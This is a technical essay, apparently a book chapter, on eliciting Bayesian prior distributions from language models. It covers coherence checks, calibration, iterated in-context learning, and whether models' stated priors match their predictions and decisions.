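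Simulation rarely singles out one prior in practice either. *STAMP* (2026), a model of where basketball players shoot from, needed priors for several standard deviations. For each candidate setting, the researchers simulated 800 data sets and compared two summaries of the simulated data with benchmarks from real games. Seven settings passed, and the researchers used all seven to see how much their conclusions varied. Such a check can rule out absurd priors, but the analyst must still choose among the rest.

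### What a language model brings to the question

Unlike the surgeon, a language model has been trained on many textbooks, papers and computer programs that use τ, so it can name a conventional prior for τ without using any information about hospitals. The conventions also differ widely. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review that combines earlier experiments, describes a half-Cauchy distribution with scale 0.3 as a common weakly informative choice for variation between studies. The median of this half-Cauchy is 0.3, compared with 1.9 for the half-t prior above. Each prior may suit its own scale of measurement, but neither contains information about surgical infections.

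Some evidence suggests that models do fall back on default priors, though it comes from other parameters. Claude Opus 4.7's default prior for unnamed variables is one example. Zou and Liu also hid the names from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had a different default and mostly gave standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.5. When Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked for weakly informative priors in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, ChatGPT and Gemini centred theirs on zero, even though their other answers showed that they had more information than those priors reflected.

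The experiment in *LLM-BI* (2025) comes closer because it included a prior for the standard deviation of the random error in a regression. The user told the language model that a value of around 15 seemed plausible, and the model returned a half-normal prior with scale 15. That prior is a textbook choice, but its most probable value is zero and its median is about 10. *LLM-BI* counts this translation of the user's statement into a prior as a success because the final estimates hardly differed from those with hand-written priors. But with 100 data points, many other priors would also have given nearly the same estimates.

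Most research on eliciting priors from language models concerns regression coefficients. Very few studies have asked for priors in a hierarchical model, and the main one is the clinical trial study by Arai and colleagues. The parameters in their prompts, α and β, are at least as hard to relate to a doctor's experience as τ. The average rate is α/β, and the standard deviation between sites, as a fraction of that average, is 1/√α. When the prompt did not name the disease, Llama's sample reply implied a median of 85% for that fraction and MedGemma's implied 38%. The two replies also implied different averages.

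Some details of the replies suggest that the models were giving familiar default values rather than using knowledge of the disease. Llama's sample reply was the same whether or not the prompt described the patients as having advanced prostate cancer. All the numbers in the sample replies were round, and MedGemma's prior for α was identical to the published prior that the study used for comparison. Naming the disease also made predictions slightly worse in four of six comparisons. This evidence is inconclusive because the differences in score were small and a model with real knowledge might also round its answers.

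The study can't show whether the models were overconfident about τ or its equivalent. The prompt required an exponential distribution for each parameter, and the 95% quantile of an exponential is always about 58 times its 5% quantile, so the models could move the prior up or down but could not change its relative width.

Software that writes Bayesian models doesn't fill this gap. In *AutoStan* (2026), an AI agent edits a model, which may be hierarchical, and keeps each change only if it improves predictions on held-out data. A poor prior for τ can pass that test if there are enough groups for the data to correct it. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) offers default priors or priors from the literature to users who have specified none, then shows them the formulas, a diagram and a summary table. A surgeon would find simulated infection counts easier to criticise than any of these.

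*Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026) presents a system that searches for published values and gives no prior when a parameter is out of scope. Out-of-scope parameters include invented ones and real quantities that nobody measures, such as latent covariances. A single prompt to a language model produced confident but unfounded priors for out-of-scope parameters in 11 of 30 cases. τ is a borderline case because nobody measures it but many published analyses estimate it.

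Another approach is to use the model's judgment only where it is more reliable. For regression, *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) takes the direction and relative size of effects from a language model and estimates the overall scale of the prior from the data. This is sensible when the data can determine the scale. But in a hierarchical model τ is the scale, and an analyst with 17 hospitals wants a prior for τ because data from so few hospitals contain little information about it.

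### Asking for τ in two ways

An analyst can test whether a language model's prior for τ reflects what it has learned about hospitals by eliciting the prior in two separate conversations. In the first, he describes the hierarchical model and asks for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of τ. In the second, he mentions no statistical model and asks for the same quantiles of the typical gap between two hospitals' infection rates, then divides them by 0.954 to get quantiles of τ. If the median of τ is 1 point in the first conversation and 4.2 in the second, at least one answer doesn't faithfully report what the language model has learned about hospitals. The analyst would have more reason to trust the second, since the training text contains real infection rates but probably few discussions of τ for bowel surgery.

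Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model might pick a conventional τ and calculate the gap from it, or pick a gap and calculate τ. A third question, such as how far apart the highest and lowest true rates are among 17 hospitals, makes this less likely. With normally distributed rates and a τ of 4.2, that difference averages about 15 points. Few people would know this offhand, though a model with time to reason could work it out.

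Changing the units is a better test of whether a model is using a default prior. The same belief about hospitals corresponds to a τ of 4.2 in percentage points, 0.042 in proportions and about 0.58 in log-odds, so a model that gives a half-Cauchy with scale 1 in all three cases is repeating a convention. The analyst can also change the operation. A typical gap of 4 percentage points is plausible for bowel surgery but not for hip replacement, where the average infection rate is 0.5%, so a prior based on knowledge should be much narrower for hip replacement.

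A model could pass all these tests and still be wrong about how much hospitals differ. For that, the analyst needs estimates of τ from real groups. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) shows how to build a yardstick from a large collection of past meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of several trials. Each meta-analysis has its own τ, and a further layer of the model describes how those values are distributed. With s for the scale of that distribution, the prediction for a new τ is:

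p(new τ | past data) = ∫ p(new τ | s) × p(s | past data) ds

The paper uses the result as a prior, but an analyst could also compare it with the prior that a language model states for the same kind of problem. If the model's prior were much narrower, specific information about the new case would be needed to justify the difference. Because the collection contains many values of τ, the analyst could also ask the model for an interval for each one and count how often the intervals contain the estimates, after allowing for error in the estimates.

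## Coherence checks and what they can show

Comparing a model's prior for τ with its prior for the gap between two hospitals is a coherence check. It uses only the rules of probability, so an analyst can run one on any prior by asking a few more questions. Analysts may therefore be tempted to substitute coherence for calibration when nobody knows the true values.

### The rules

A set of answers is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. The table lists the main rules and, for each, answers about one hospital's infection rate that would break it.

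| Rule | In symbols | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles rise with probability | F⁻¹(p) ≤ F⁻¹(r) whenever p < r | A median of 8% and a 75% quantile of 7% |
| Complements add up to one | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.6 for a rate below 8%, 0.5 for 8% or more |
| Totals match their parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B exclude each other | 0.3 for below 6%, 0.3 for 6% to 8%, 0.7 for below 8% |
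| Adding a condition can't raise a probability | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | 0.2 for above 12%, 0.3 for above 12% with an outbreak |
| Law of total probability | P(A) = Σ P(z) × P(A given z) | 0.3 if the hospital is large, 0.4 if it is small, 0.5 overall |
| Updates agree with Bayes' rule | P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B) | 0.5 for B, 0.3 for A and B, 0.7 for A given B |

### The betting argument

The classic reason for obeying these rules comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as betting prices. It has four premises:

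1. The surgeon's probability for an event is the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.
2. If she finds each of several bets fair, she will accept them all together.
3. If her prices break the rules, someone can put together bets she accepts that lose her money whatever happens.
4. Beliefs that commit a person to a certain loss are defective.

The third premise is a theorem. If the surgeon pays $0.60 for a ticket on an event and $0.50 for a ticket on its complement, she spends $1.10, and exactly one ticket pays $1, so she loses $0.10 either way. If her prices added up to $0.90 instead, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from her, and she would again lose $0.10. By the converse theorem, nobody can build a sure loss out of prices that obey the rules.

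The argument for Bayes' rule uses three bets. The surgeon's price for A given B is 0.7, so she pays 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and B both happen, with a refund if B doesn't. She also buys seven tenths of a ticket on B for 35 cents and sells a ticket on "A and B" for 30 cents. The payouts cancel, so she loses 5 cents whatever happens. This argument covers only the bets she makes now. Showing that she should move to 0.6 when she learns B requires a further premise, that she has a fixed plan for revising her prices and the bookmaker knows the plan.

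The standard objection is to the first premise, since what people will pay for a bet depends on more than what they believe. The surgeon might pay only 40 cents for a ticket on an event she thinks has an even chance, because she dislikes gambling or suspects that anyone offering her a bet on infection rates knows something she doesn't. The second premise is doubtful too, because she can refuse the second ticket if she notices that the two cost $1.10 together. Defenders reply that the loss only illustrates the fault, which is that she puts two values on the same thing, and that her beliefs would still conflict if she refused the bet.

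A language model has no money to lose, so an argument from accuracy suits it better. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, cite a theorem that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. If the surgeon replaces 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.55 and 0.45, her total squared error falls from 0.410 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it doesn't. Becoming coherent makes her more accurate either way, but nearly all of her error remains.

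### Asking for more than is needed

Protocols for human experts apply the rules through over-specification, which means asking more questions than the distribution requires, so that some answers should follow from others. In the interview that Stael von Holstein and Matheson describe, the interviewer elicits the expert's curve twice, once with the probability wheel and once with the interval technique. If the two sets of answers disagree, the interviewer shows her the conflict and has her resolve it.

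Their neatest check resembles roulette. The expert has one chip and wins a hypothetical $1,000 if she places it on the interval that contains the true value. She has no preference between betting below 230 and above 230, so 230 is her median. The interviewer splits each side in the same way to find her quartiles, 200 and 270, which gives four intervals with a probability of 25% each. Finally, the interviewer asks whether she would rather bet that the value is inside or outside the range from 200 to 270. Each has a probability of 50%, so she should be indifferent.

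If she prefers to bet on the two outer intervals, her combined probability for them is above one half and her quartiles are too close together, which is the usual error with the interval technique. The interviewer explains the inconsistency and they review all the answers. In theory the question is redundant, because her median and quartiles already fix the probabilities of all four intervals. It works in practice because she has never considered the two outer intervals together, so she has to make a new judgment, which can disagree with her earlier ones.

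Like the interview's other checks, this one can't expose an expert who sincerely believes in quartiles that are too narrow.

If an analyst puts the same question to a language model in the same conversation, the model can get 50% by adding 25% and 25%, because the conversation already identifies 200 and 270 as its quartiles. To get closer to the human check, the analyst can open a new conversation and ask for the probability that the value lies between 200 and 270, without mentioning that these numbers are quartiles. An answer of 35% would mean that the quartiles are too close together by the model's own estimate.

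### Models in separate conversations

Zhu and Griffiths ran an early test of this kind. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them about the weather and half about politics. One pair was whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. They put the models' answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

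P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

People's answers typically satisfy the first equation on average but give a positive result for the second. All four language models showed the same pattern. The larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation is that respondents pull every answer towards one half. Suppose a respondent starts from coherent probabilities but reports 0.8p + 0.1 in place of each probability p. In the first equation, two of the extra 0.1s are added and two are subtracted, so they cancel. In the second, two are added and one is subtracted, so the total is 0.1. The respondent also passes the most popular check, because the answers for an event and its complement still add up to one. A respondent can therefore pass some checks even when almost every answer is distorted.

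Splitting the possibilities into more parts exposes this bias. Three exclusive possibilities would get a total probability of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and ten would get 1.8. If someone builds a prior by asking for the probability of each of ten ranges, rescaling the answers to add up to one would give a distribution that is much too flat.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a similar pattern in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels, for example that a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should have added up to one, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of one.

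They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and its result depended on how they obtained the probabilities. When the model stated its probabilities, the average miss for a label and its negation was 0.122. When they calculated the probabilities from how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", the average miss was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

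The best current models do better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven, asking for every probability in a separate conversation. In one item, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model has to give the probability that it will close, the probability that one source, a newspaper, is careful rather than careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers satisfy the law of total probability:

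0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Simple totals were nearly perfect, with a median miss of at most 0.02 for every model. The models did less well on the law of total probability. On average, the direct answer differed from the weighted sum by 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent of the seven. Near 50%, those gaps are about 2, 3 and 9 percentage points.

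The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of question. On invented problems that supplied every number, so that the model only had to calculate, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On the hardest items, which combined several claims and described the evidence in words such as "usually", the gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.80. Asking for a prior is more like the second kind, because the prompt contains no numbers to calculate with.

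### Updates and Bayes' rule

In a textbook example of Bayes' rule, 10% of cases have a condition, and a test is positive for 90% of those and 10% of the rest, so half of the positive results are correct. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave problems like this to models that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3-8B. The errors were small when the prompt laid out the numbers and asked for one answer.

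Jhang mainly tested whether asking for several estimates at once reduces bias, as averaging a person's two guesses can. The models gave either one answer or five weighted estimates in experiments on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, combined events and default options. Only 11 of the 45 tests fixed in advance confirmed an effect, and some of those effects reduced bias while others increased it. One prompt revealed that an event had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 10.7 percentage points, but reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2.

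A follow-up measured how far four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, were from the exact answers to Bayes problems. The average error was 5.1 points when the models gave a single answer, 7.8 when they gave five estimates and 10.5 when they gave five estimates with weights. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic cut the error to 0.8. Applying the weights to estimates a model had already written changed the error by only 0.05 points. Over-specification can therefore change the answers it is supposed to check, at least when the model answers the extra questions in the same reply.

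Jhang also asked about combined events, such as a man driving a lorry for a living and belonging to a birdwatching club. P(A and B) should never exceed P(B). In four of the six setups, P(A and B) minus P(B) was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the model gave each probability in a separate conversation than when it gave them all in one reply. Asking related questions together makes a model's answers look more coherent.

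Most evidence comes without numbers. The experiments in *Hearsay or Fact?* used everyday scenes, each paired with a statement about the scene and an extra sentence that people had labelled as making the statement more or less likely. Models gave the statement's probability without the extra sentence in one conversation and with it in another. In all 15 setups, the probabilities moved in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. Introducing the extra sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 setups, by 2 to 9 points.

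Doubt about hearsay is a good reason to update less, but not to update in the opposite direction. Yet hearsay also raised the share of answers that moved the wrong way, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2, a small open model. These reversals aren't incoherent in themselves, because the rules of probability don't determine whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower an estimate. The labels can also be wrong, and in a spot check the researcher agreed with only 17 of 20.

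The labels give only a direction, so they can't show whether the updates were the right size. An analyst can test that by also asking how probable the evidence would be if the statement were true and if it were false. Suppose a model's prior is 0.4 and it puts those two probabilities at 0.6 and 0.2. Its posterior should then be:

0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.67

If it answers 0.5 instead, its answers are incoherent, whatever the truth is. Changing the answer format can also reveal that no single set of beliefs fits all of a model's answers. When OLMo-2 gave single answers, its probabilities after a strengthening sentence and after a weakening one were 40 points apart on average. When it gave five weighted estimates, they were only about 13 points apart.

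Bayes' rule also implies that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter when order carries no information. For example, suppose a hospital records s infections in n operations, and the analyst starts from a common default prior. The probability that the next patient is infected is:

(s + ½) / (n + 1)

With 3 infections in 10 operations, the estimate is 0.32 regardless of which patients were infected. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the same examples in 16 different orders. Its predictions varied with the order, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points (a variance of 0.0051).

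They argue that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction but that a model can still come close to it. After 256 examples of a two-way outcome, the 7-billion-parameter model's log loss was 0.020 bits per outcome higher than that of exact Bayesian prediction, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits higher. A 50-50 guess about a coin flip has a log loss of one bit, so these differences are tiny. This is a good reason not to treat every violation as fatal. But the result concerns predictions made after hundreds of examples, whereas a prior is what a respondent believes before seeing any.

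*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses a related test based on the martingale property. Under this property, a respondent's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions they would make after each possible next observation, weighted by that observation's probability. For example, someone who expects to be more worried tomorrow, whatever happens, should be more worried now.

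### What a pass proves

A set of answers must be coherent to describe one distribution, but coherence doesn't make that distribution calibrated. Suppose a respondent knows nothing about a quantity and invents a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. He gives quartiles of 46.6 and 53.4 and puts the chance of a value above 55 at 16%. He is indifferent between betting that the value falls between his quartiles and betting that it falls outside them, his probabilities for an event and its complement add up to one, and he can update repeatedly by Bayes' rule. He passes every check, even though the true value may be 90.

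Passing such checks takes a person some thought. Most people can't work out the quantiles of a normal distribution in their heads, so when a surgeon's answers to differently worded questions agree, they probably reflect a settled opinion. A language model can easily do the arithmetic. If it gives a mean, a standard deviation and five consistent quantiles in one reply, that is good evidence that it can calculate, but almost no evidence that its answers draw on any knowledge of infections.

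Checks across separate conversations are more informative because the model can't copy one answer from another. When the answers agree, they probably have a common source, but that source might still be a habit. A model that made up the same N(50, 5²) in every conversation would pass this check too.

As with τ, changing the units makes a habit easier to catch. Quantiles for a hospital stay in hours should be 24 times those in days, and a model that likes the number 50 will fail. A model that has learned an outdated figure will pass, however, because it can convert the wrong figure correctly. (Whether the model's predictions match the prior it stated is another matter, and needs a different kind of test.)

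Each of Potash's items had a correct probability, so the results show how inaccurate coherent answers can be. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were within 0.08 log-odds of its own weighted sums but 0.34 from the correct answers, which is about 8 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of that error came from guessing what number a word like "usually" stood for, and an expert's prior often rests on the same kind of guess.

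### What a failure reveals

Coherence checks are still worth running because failures are informative. If a model gives 0.6 and 0.5 to an event and its complement, at least one answer must be off by 0.05 or more, whatever the correct probability is. Answers that sum to exactly one imply no minimum error. In Potash's data, answers that differed from the model's own weighted sum by more than 0.5 log-odds had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of answers that nearly matched it. Part of this difference is inevitable because incoherent answers must contain some error, but an analyst with 200 priors and no true values can still use the check to decide which priors to distrust.

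Failing a coherence check doesn't show which answer is wrong. Across all of Potash's items, the weighted sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two clearly disagreed, the weighted sum was usually closer for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the direct answer was usually closer for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The right response depends on which check fails. Quantiles in the wrong order usually mean that the respondent misread the question, so the analyst should rewrite the question. If the probabilities of an event and its complement don't add up to one, the model may favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, and asking both ways will show by how much. If those probabilities do add up to one, but the probabilities for a longer list of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than one, the answers are probably too close to one half.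 If the model gives the same number after the units change, that number is a default, and the analyst should discard it. If the order of the background facts affects the prior, the analyst can shuffle them and see how much the prior changes.

It also matters whether a failure persists. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 log-odds. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, and its lasting gap was estimated at 0.11, which could easily be zero. Averaging repeated answers would therefore remove much of GLM's gap. It would not help with Gemini, whose lasting gap was 0.28. A fixed correction would not help Gemini either, because the conflicts pointed in different directions on different items.

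An analyst can always make the answers agree with each other by rescaling them or fitting a curve through them. Analysts who do this should keep the original answers, because the size of the correction is evidence about the prior and can't be recovered from the adjusted answers alone.

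## Whether a model uses the prior it states

A language model's stated priors can pass every coherence check and still be unrelated to anything else it does. Methods for eliciting priors from people assume that a surgeon, for example, has a belief about infection rates before anyone asks her, and that the same belief guides her when she advises a patient. If a language model has no such belief, even good questions cannot elicit one.

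### Three candidates for a model's belief

An analyst could look for a model's belief about an infection rate in three places:

- the distribution that the model states when he asks for one
- the spread of its answers when he asks for the rate many times, or the probabilities it gives to the possible next words and digits, which produce that spread
- the implicit prior behind its predictions, meaning the prior that a respondent who follows Bayes' rule would need in order to make the same predictions

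A model's stated prior, the spread of its repeated answers, and the prior implied by its response to new data can all differ. Suppose a model states a normal prior for one hospital's infection rate, with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 2 points. An analyst then asks for the rate in 100 separate conversations, and the answers average 8% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Finally, the analyst tells the model that the hospital has recorded 8 infections in 50 operations and asks for the probability that the next patient will get one. The model answers 14%.

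The stated prior counts for about 184 operations, so it implies an answer of 9.7%. To work out which prior would give 14%, the analyst can use a result from *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026). If the prior has mean m and counts for w observations, and n new observations contain a proportion π of infections, the prediction is:

(w × m + n × π) / (w + n)

With m = 0.08, n = 50 and π = 0.16, the prediction is 14% only if w is about 17. A prior worth 17 operations has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. Although all three distributions have the same mean, the model's uncertainty is therefore half a point, two points or more than six, depending on which distribution the analyst uses.

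None of the three is obviously the model's real belief. The spread of repeated answers depends on what the prompt asks for. For example, a respondent who is very unsure but always gives the middle of their distribution will show no spread.

Even when a prompt asks for a random draw, models are bad at producing one. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked it to flip the coin, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The model had the information it needed, since the prompt supplied the right distribution and, in five common families, the model could name the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time. Larger models' draws were no better. Training the small model to match its draws to the target reduced the 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the stated 0.5%.

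Repeated answers are also no more accurate a guide to what a model knows than the distribution it states. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared distributions of human behaviour that a model produced by answering many times as an individual with those it stated all at once. The stated distributions tended to be closer to the human data. The test measured how well models describe variation between people, which differs somewhat from uncertainty about a single number.

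*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* found that the internal activity of Llama-2-7B predicts the spread of its next 100 draws quite well. The paper calls the resulting intervals well calibrated, in the sense that they contain the right share of the model's own draws. The experiment did not compare either the activity or the draws with a distribution the model had stated, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the prior it states.

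The implicit prior has a different weakness, because several beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) makes this point about choices. For example, an analyst who sees only that a model recommends an operation learns that the model's estimate of the risk is below some threshold, but not how far below.

### AutoElicit

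*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) compared stated priors with implicit ones on five medical problems. The priors were for regression coefficients, such as the effect of blood pressure on the progression of diabetes.

To collect the stated priors, they wrote a prompt in two parts, had a language model rephrase each part ten times, and combined the results into 100 versions. Each version asked for a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k for every coefficient. They then pooled the 100 normal distributions, with weights π_k that add up to one:

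p(θ) = Σ π_k × N(θ | μ_k, σ_k²)

The variance of the pooled prior is the average of the σ_k² plus the variance of the means across versions, so the prior gets wider if the model's answer depends on the wording. The wording did matter, since using 49 versions instead of 100 noticeably changed the pooled prior on every dataset. This had little effect on predictions once the researchers added real data.

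To find the implicit prior, they told GPT-3.5-turbo to predict outcomes as a linear model would, without showing it any real cases. They gave it 25 made-up patients at a time and fitted a linear formula to its predictions. With one variable, for instance, predictions of 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2 would imply a coefficient of 2. Each set of fitted coefficients is one draw from the implicit prior. They repeated the procedure five times for each version of the prompt.

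They measured the difference between the two priors with the energy statistic. If X and X′ are independent draws from the stated prior, and Y and Y′ from the implicit one, it is:

H = (2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|) / (2E|X − Y|)

H is 0 when the distributions are identical and can't exceed 1. It was 0.15 for an underactive thyroid, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for diabetes and 0.39 for urinary tract infections. For two normal curves of equal width, an H of 0.15 means their centres are roughly 0.85 standard deviations apart, and an H of 0.39 means they are roughly 1.7 apart. These differences are large, given that both distributions are supposed to represent the same belief.

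Most of the implicit priors were centred near zero, which implies that the variables had little effect, while the stated priors were more definite. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had relevant knowledge but couldn't use it when predicting. An artificial task supports this explanation. When they gave the model the exact formula y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, its stated priors were close to the right coefficients, but its predictions were poor and it avoided negative numbers. If a model struggles with arithmetic, its implicit prior partly reflects that weakness. Current models calculate far better than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the gap between stated and implicit priors may well be smaller now.

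Another result from the same task suggests that stated priors can be unreliable too. When the prompt said only that the relationship was linear, the model had no information about the size of the coefficients. It still gave the first coefficient a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, with similar answers across all 100 versions. The true value was 2, far outside the implied 90% interval of 0.30 to 0.70. A model can therefore answer many versions of a question consistently without any knowledge to base the answer on.

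Capstick and colleagues also tested whether the model updated its predictions as Bayes' rule requires. They showed it 25 real cases, extracted its implicit distribution again, and compared that distribution with the posterior they calculated from its implicit prior and the same cases. On two of the four datasets, the model's predictions no longer followed a linear formula, so the fitted coefficients mean little. On the diabetes dataset, the model's updating was close to Bayes' rule, with an average H of 0.02. On the heart disease dataset, the average H was 0.04, and they judged that the two distributions differed. Both values are much smaller than the gaps between stated and implicit priors, so on these two datasets GPT-3.5-turbo came closer to updating correctly than to using the prior it had stated.

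### Chains of answers

Another approach avoids asking for a distribution at all. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, borrowed a method that psychologists use with people, in which each answer supplies the data for the next question. For men's lifespans, it works like this:

1. The experimenter picks a random starting age.
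2. He tells the model that a man is this age and asks how long the man will live.
3. He draws a new age at random between 1 and the model's answer, as if he had met the man at a random point in his life.
4. He asks about a man of the new age, and so on.

One chain might start at age 90, and the model might answer 95. The next age is drawn at random between 1 and 95. If it is 31, the model might answer 79. The next two ages might be 62 and 12, with answers of 84 and 77. After a few steps the starting age no longer matters, and the analyst treats the final answers from many such chains as draws from the implicit prior.

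The reason is that the prior reproduces itself. Suppose the current answer h follows the prior p(h), and the experimenter draws an age d from p(d | h). If the model's next answer h′ is a random draw from its posterior, then the distribution of h′ is:

Σ_d p(h′ | d) × Σ_h p(d | h) × p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) × p(d) = p(h′)

Under mild conditions, chains that start elsewhere also approach this distribution. The argument requires that the model follow Bayes' rule, have the same prior at every step, and correctly assume how the experimenter generates the ages. The model must also answer with a random draw from its posterior instead of its best guess.

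Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps with GPT-4 and compared the results with earlier experiments on people. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's for lifespans and five other everyday quantities, such as the length of poems and the baking time of cakes. They had to judge this by eye, because the human results exist only as published graphs. People overestimate how long the pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4 was more accurate. The lifespan chains settled after about two steps, but those for film revenues took 11 of the 12.

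They also used a recovered implicit prior to predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions about cause and effect. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the flat prior, but the typical error was slightly larger. The recovered prior therefore explains GPT-4's behaviour only a little better than assuming no prior knowledge.

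The assumptions are also doubtful. Zhu and Griffiths cite theoretical work in which learning from a prompt amounts to Bayesian inference, but *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this result concerns an ideal predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial data and does not extend to any prompt in ordinary language.

The assumption about random draws fails for at least some models. In the coin version of the experiment, the model sees the results of ten flips and predicts the number of heads in 100 more. The prior inferred from GPT-4's chains was U-shaped, as if most coins landed nearly always heads or nearly always tails. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that a respondent with no prior would produce the same shape. A respondent that repeats the proportion it has just seen predicts 70% after 7 heads in 10. The next ten flips,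 drawn at that rate, might include 9 heads, so it then predicts 90%. Eventually a set of ten flips is all heads or all tails, and the chain stays at that value. The share of chains that end at all heads equals the proportion of heads they started with.

Cui and Yu therefore vary the starting value, which should not change the final distribution if the model is drawing from a posterior. GPT-4o-mini failed this test and behaved like the respondent that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, but their priors were bell-shaped and centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o ended at all heads wherever it started, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, but its U shape is weak evidence that it believes coins are biased.

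Every model passed the test on lifespans, but passing doesn't show that the width of the distribution is right. Suppose a model's implicit prior for lifespans is roughly normal, with a mean of 78 years and a standard deviation of 12, and the model always answers with the median of its posterior. Its chains will settle on the same distribution from any starting age, with about 90% of the answers between 76 and 83, whereas the prior's 90% interval runs from 58 to 98. An analyst who read the chain as the prior would conclude that the model was extremely overconfident, but the narrowness comes from always answering with the median.

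The median can be misleading too. Zhu and Griffiths also gave GPT-4 a date for the arrival of human-level AI, asked when superhuman AI would follow, and ran the answers through a chain, which gave a median of 2042. A respondent that always added nine and a half years to the date in the prompt would produce the same median from any starting date, even though its rule specifies only the gap between the two events.

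### Stated probabilities and decisions

More recent studies compare what models state with what they decide. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* asked four models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the patient, adding the diagnosis shouldn't improve predictions of who is ill. In all 16 combinations of model and medical problem, a statistical test found that the diagnosis added information, though usually not much. Including it reduced the squared error of the predictions by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

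Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a single belief behind many kinds of answer. They put 16 questions to each of nine models about each of 500 cases, in three fields: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For each case, they estimated one hidden number z between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was:

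logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(z) is the log-odds of z, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer summary of the weaker models, which also tended to require a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

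This is the best evidence that the first premise can hold for a language model. But each question had two possible outcomes, so a single probability could describe the model's whole belief. A prior for an infection rate also has a width, and none of these tests measured whether a model's decisions depend on the width it states.

The belief also depends partly on the reasoning that precedes the answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and took several probabilities from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An analyst who asks only once might therefore get a different probability by asking again.

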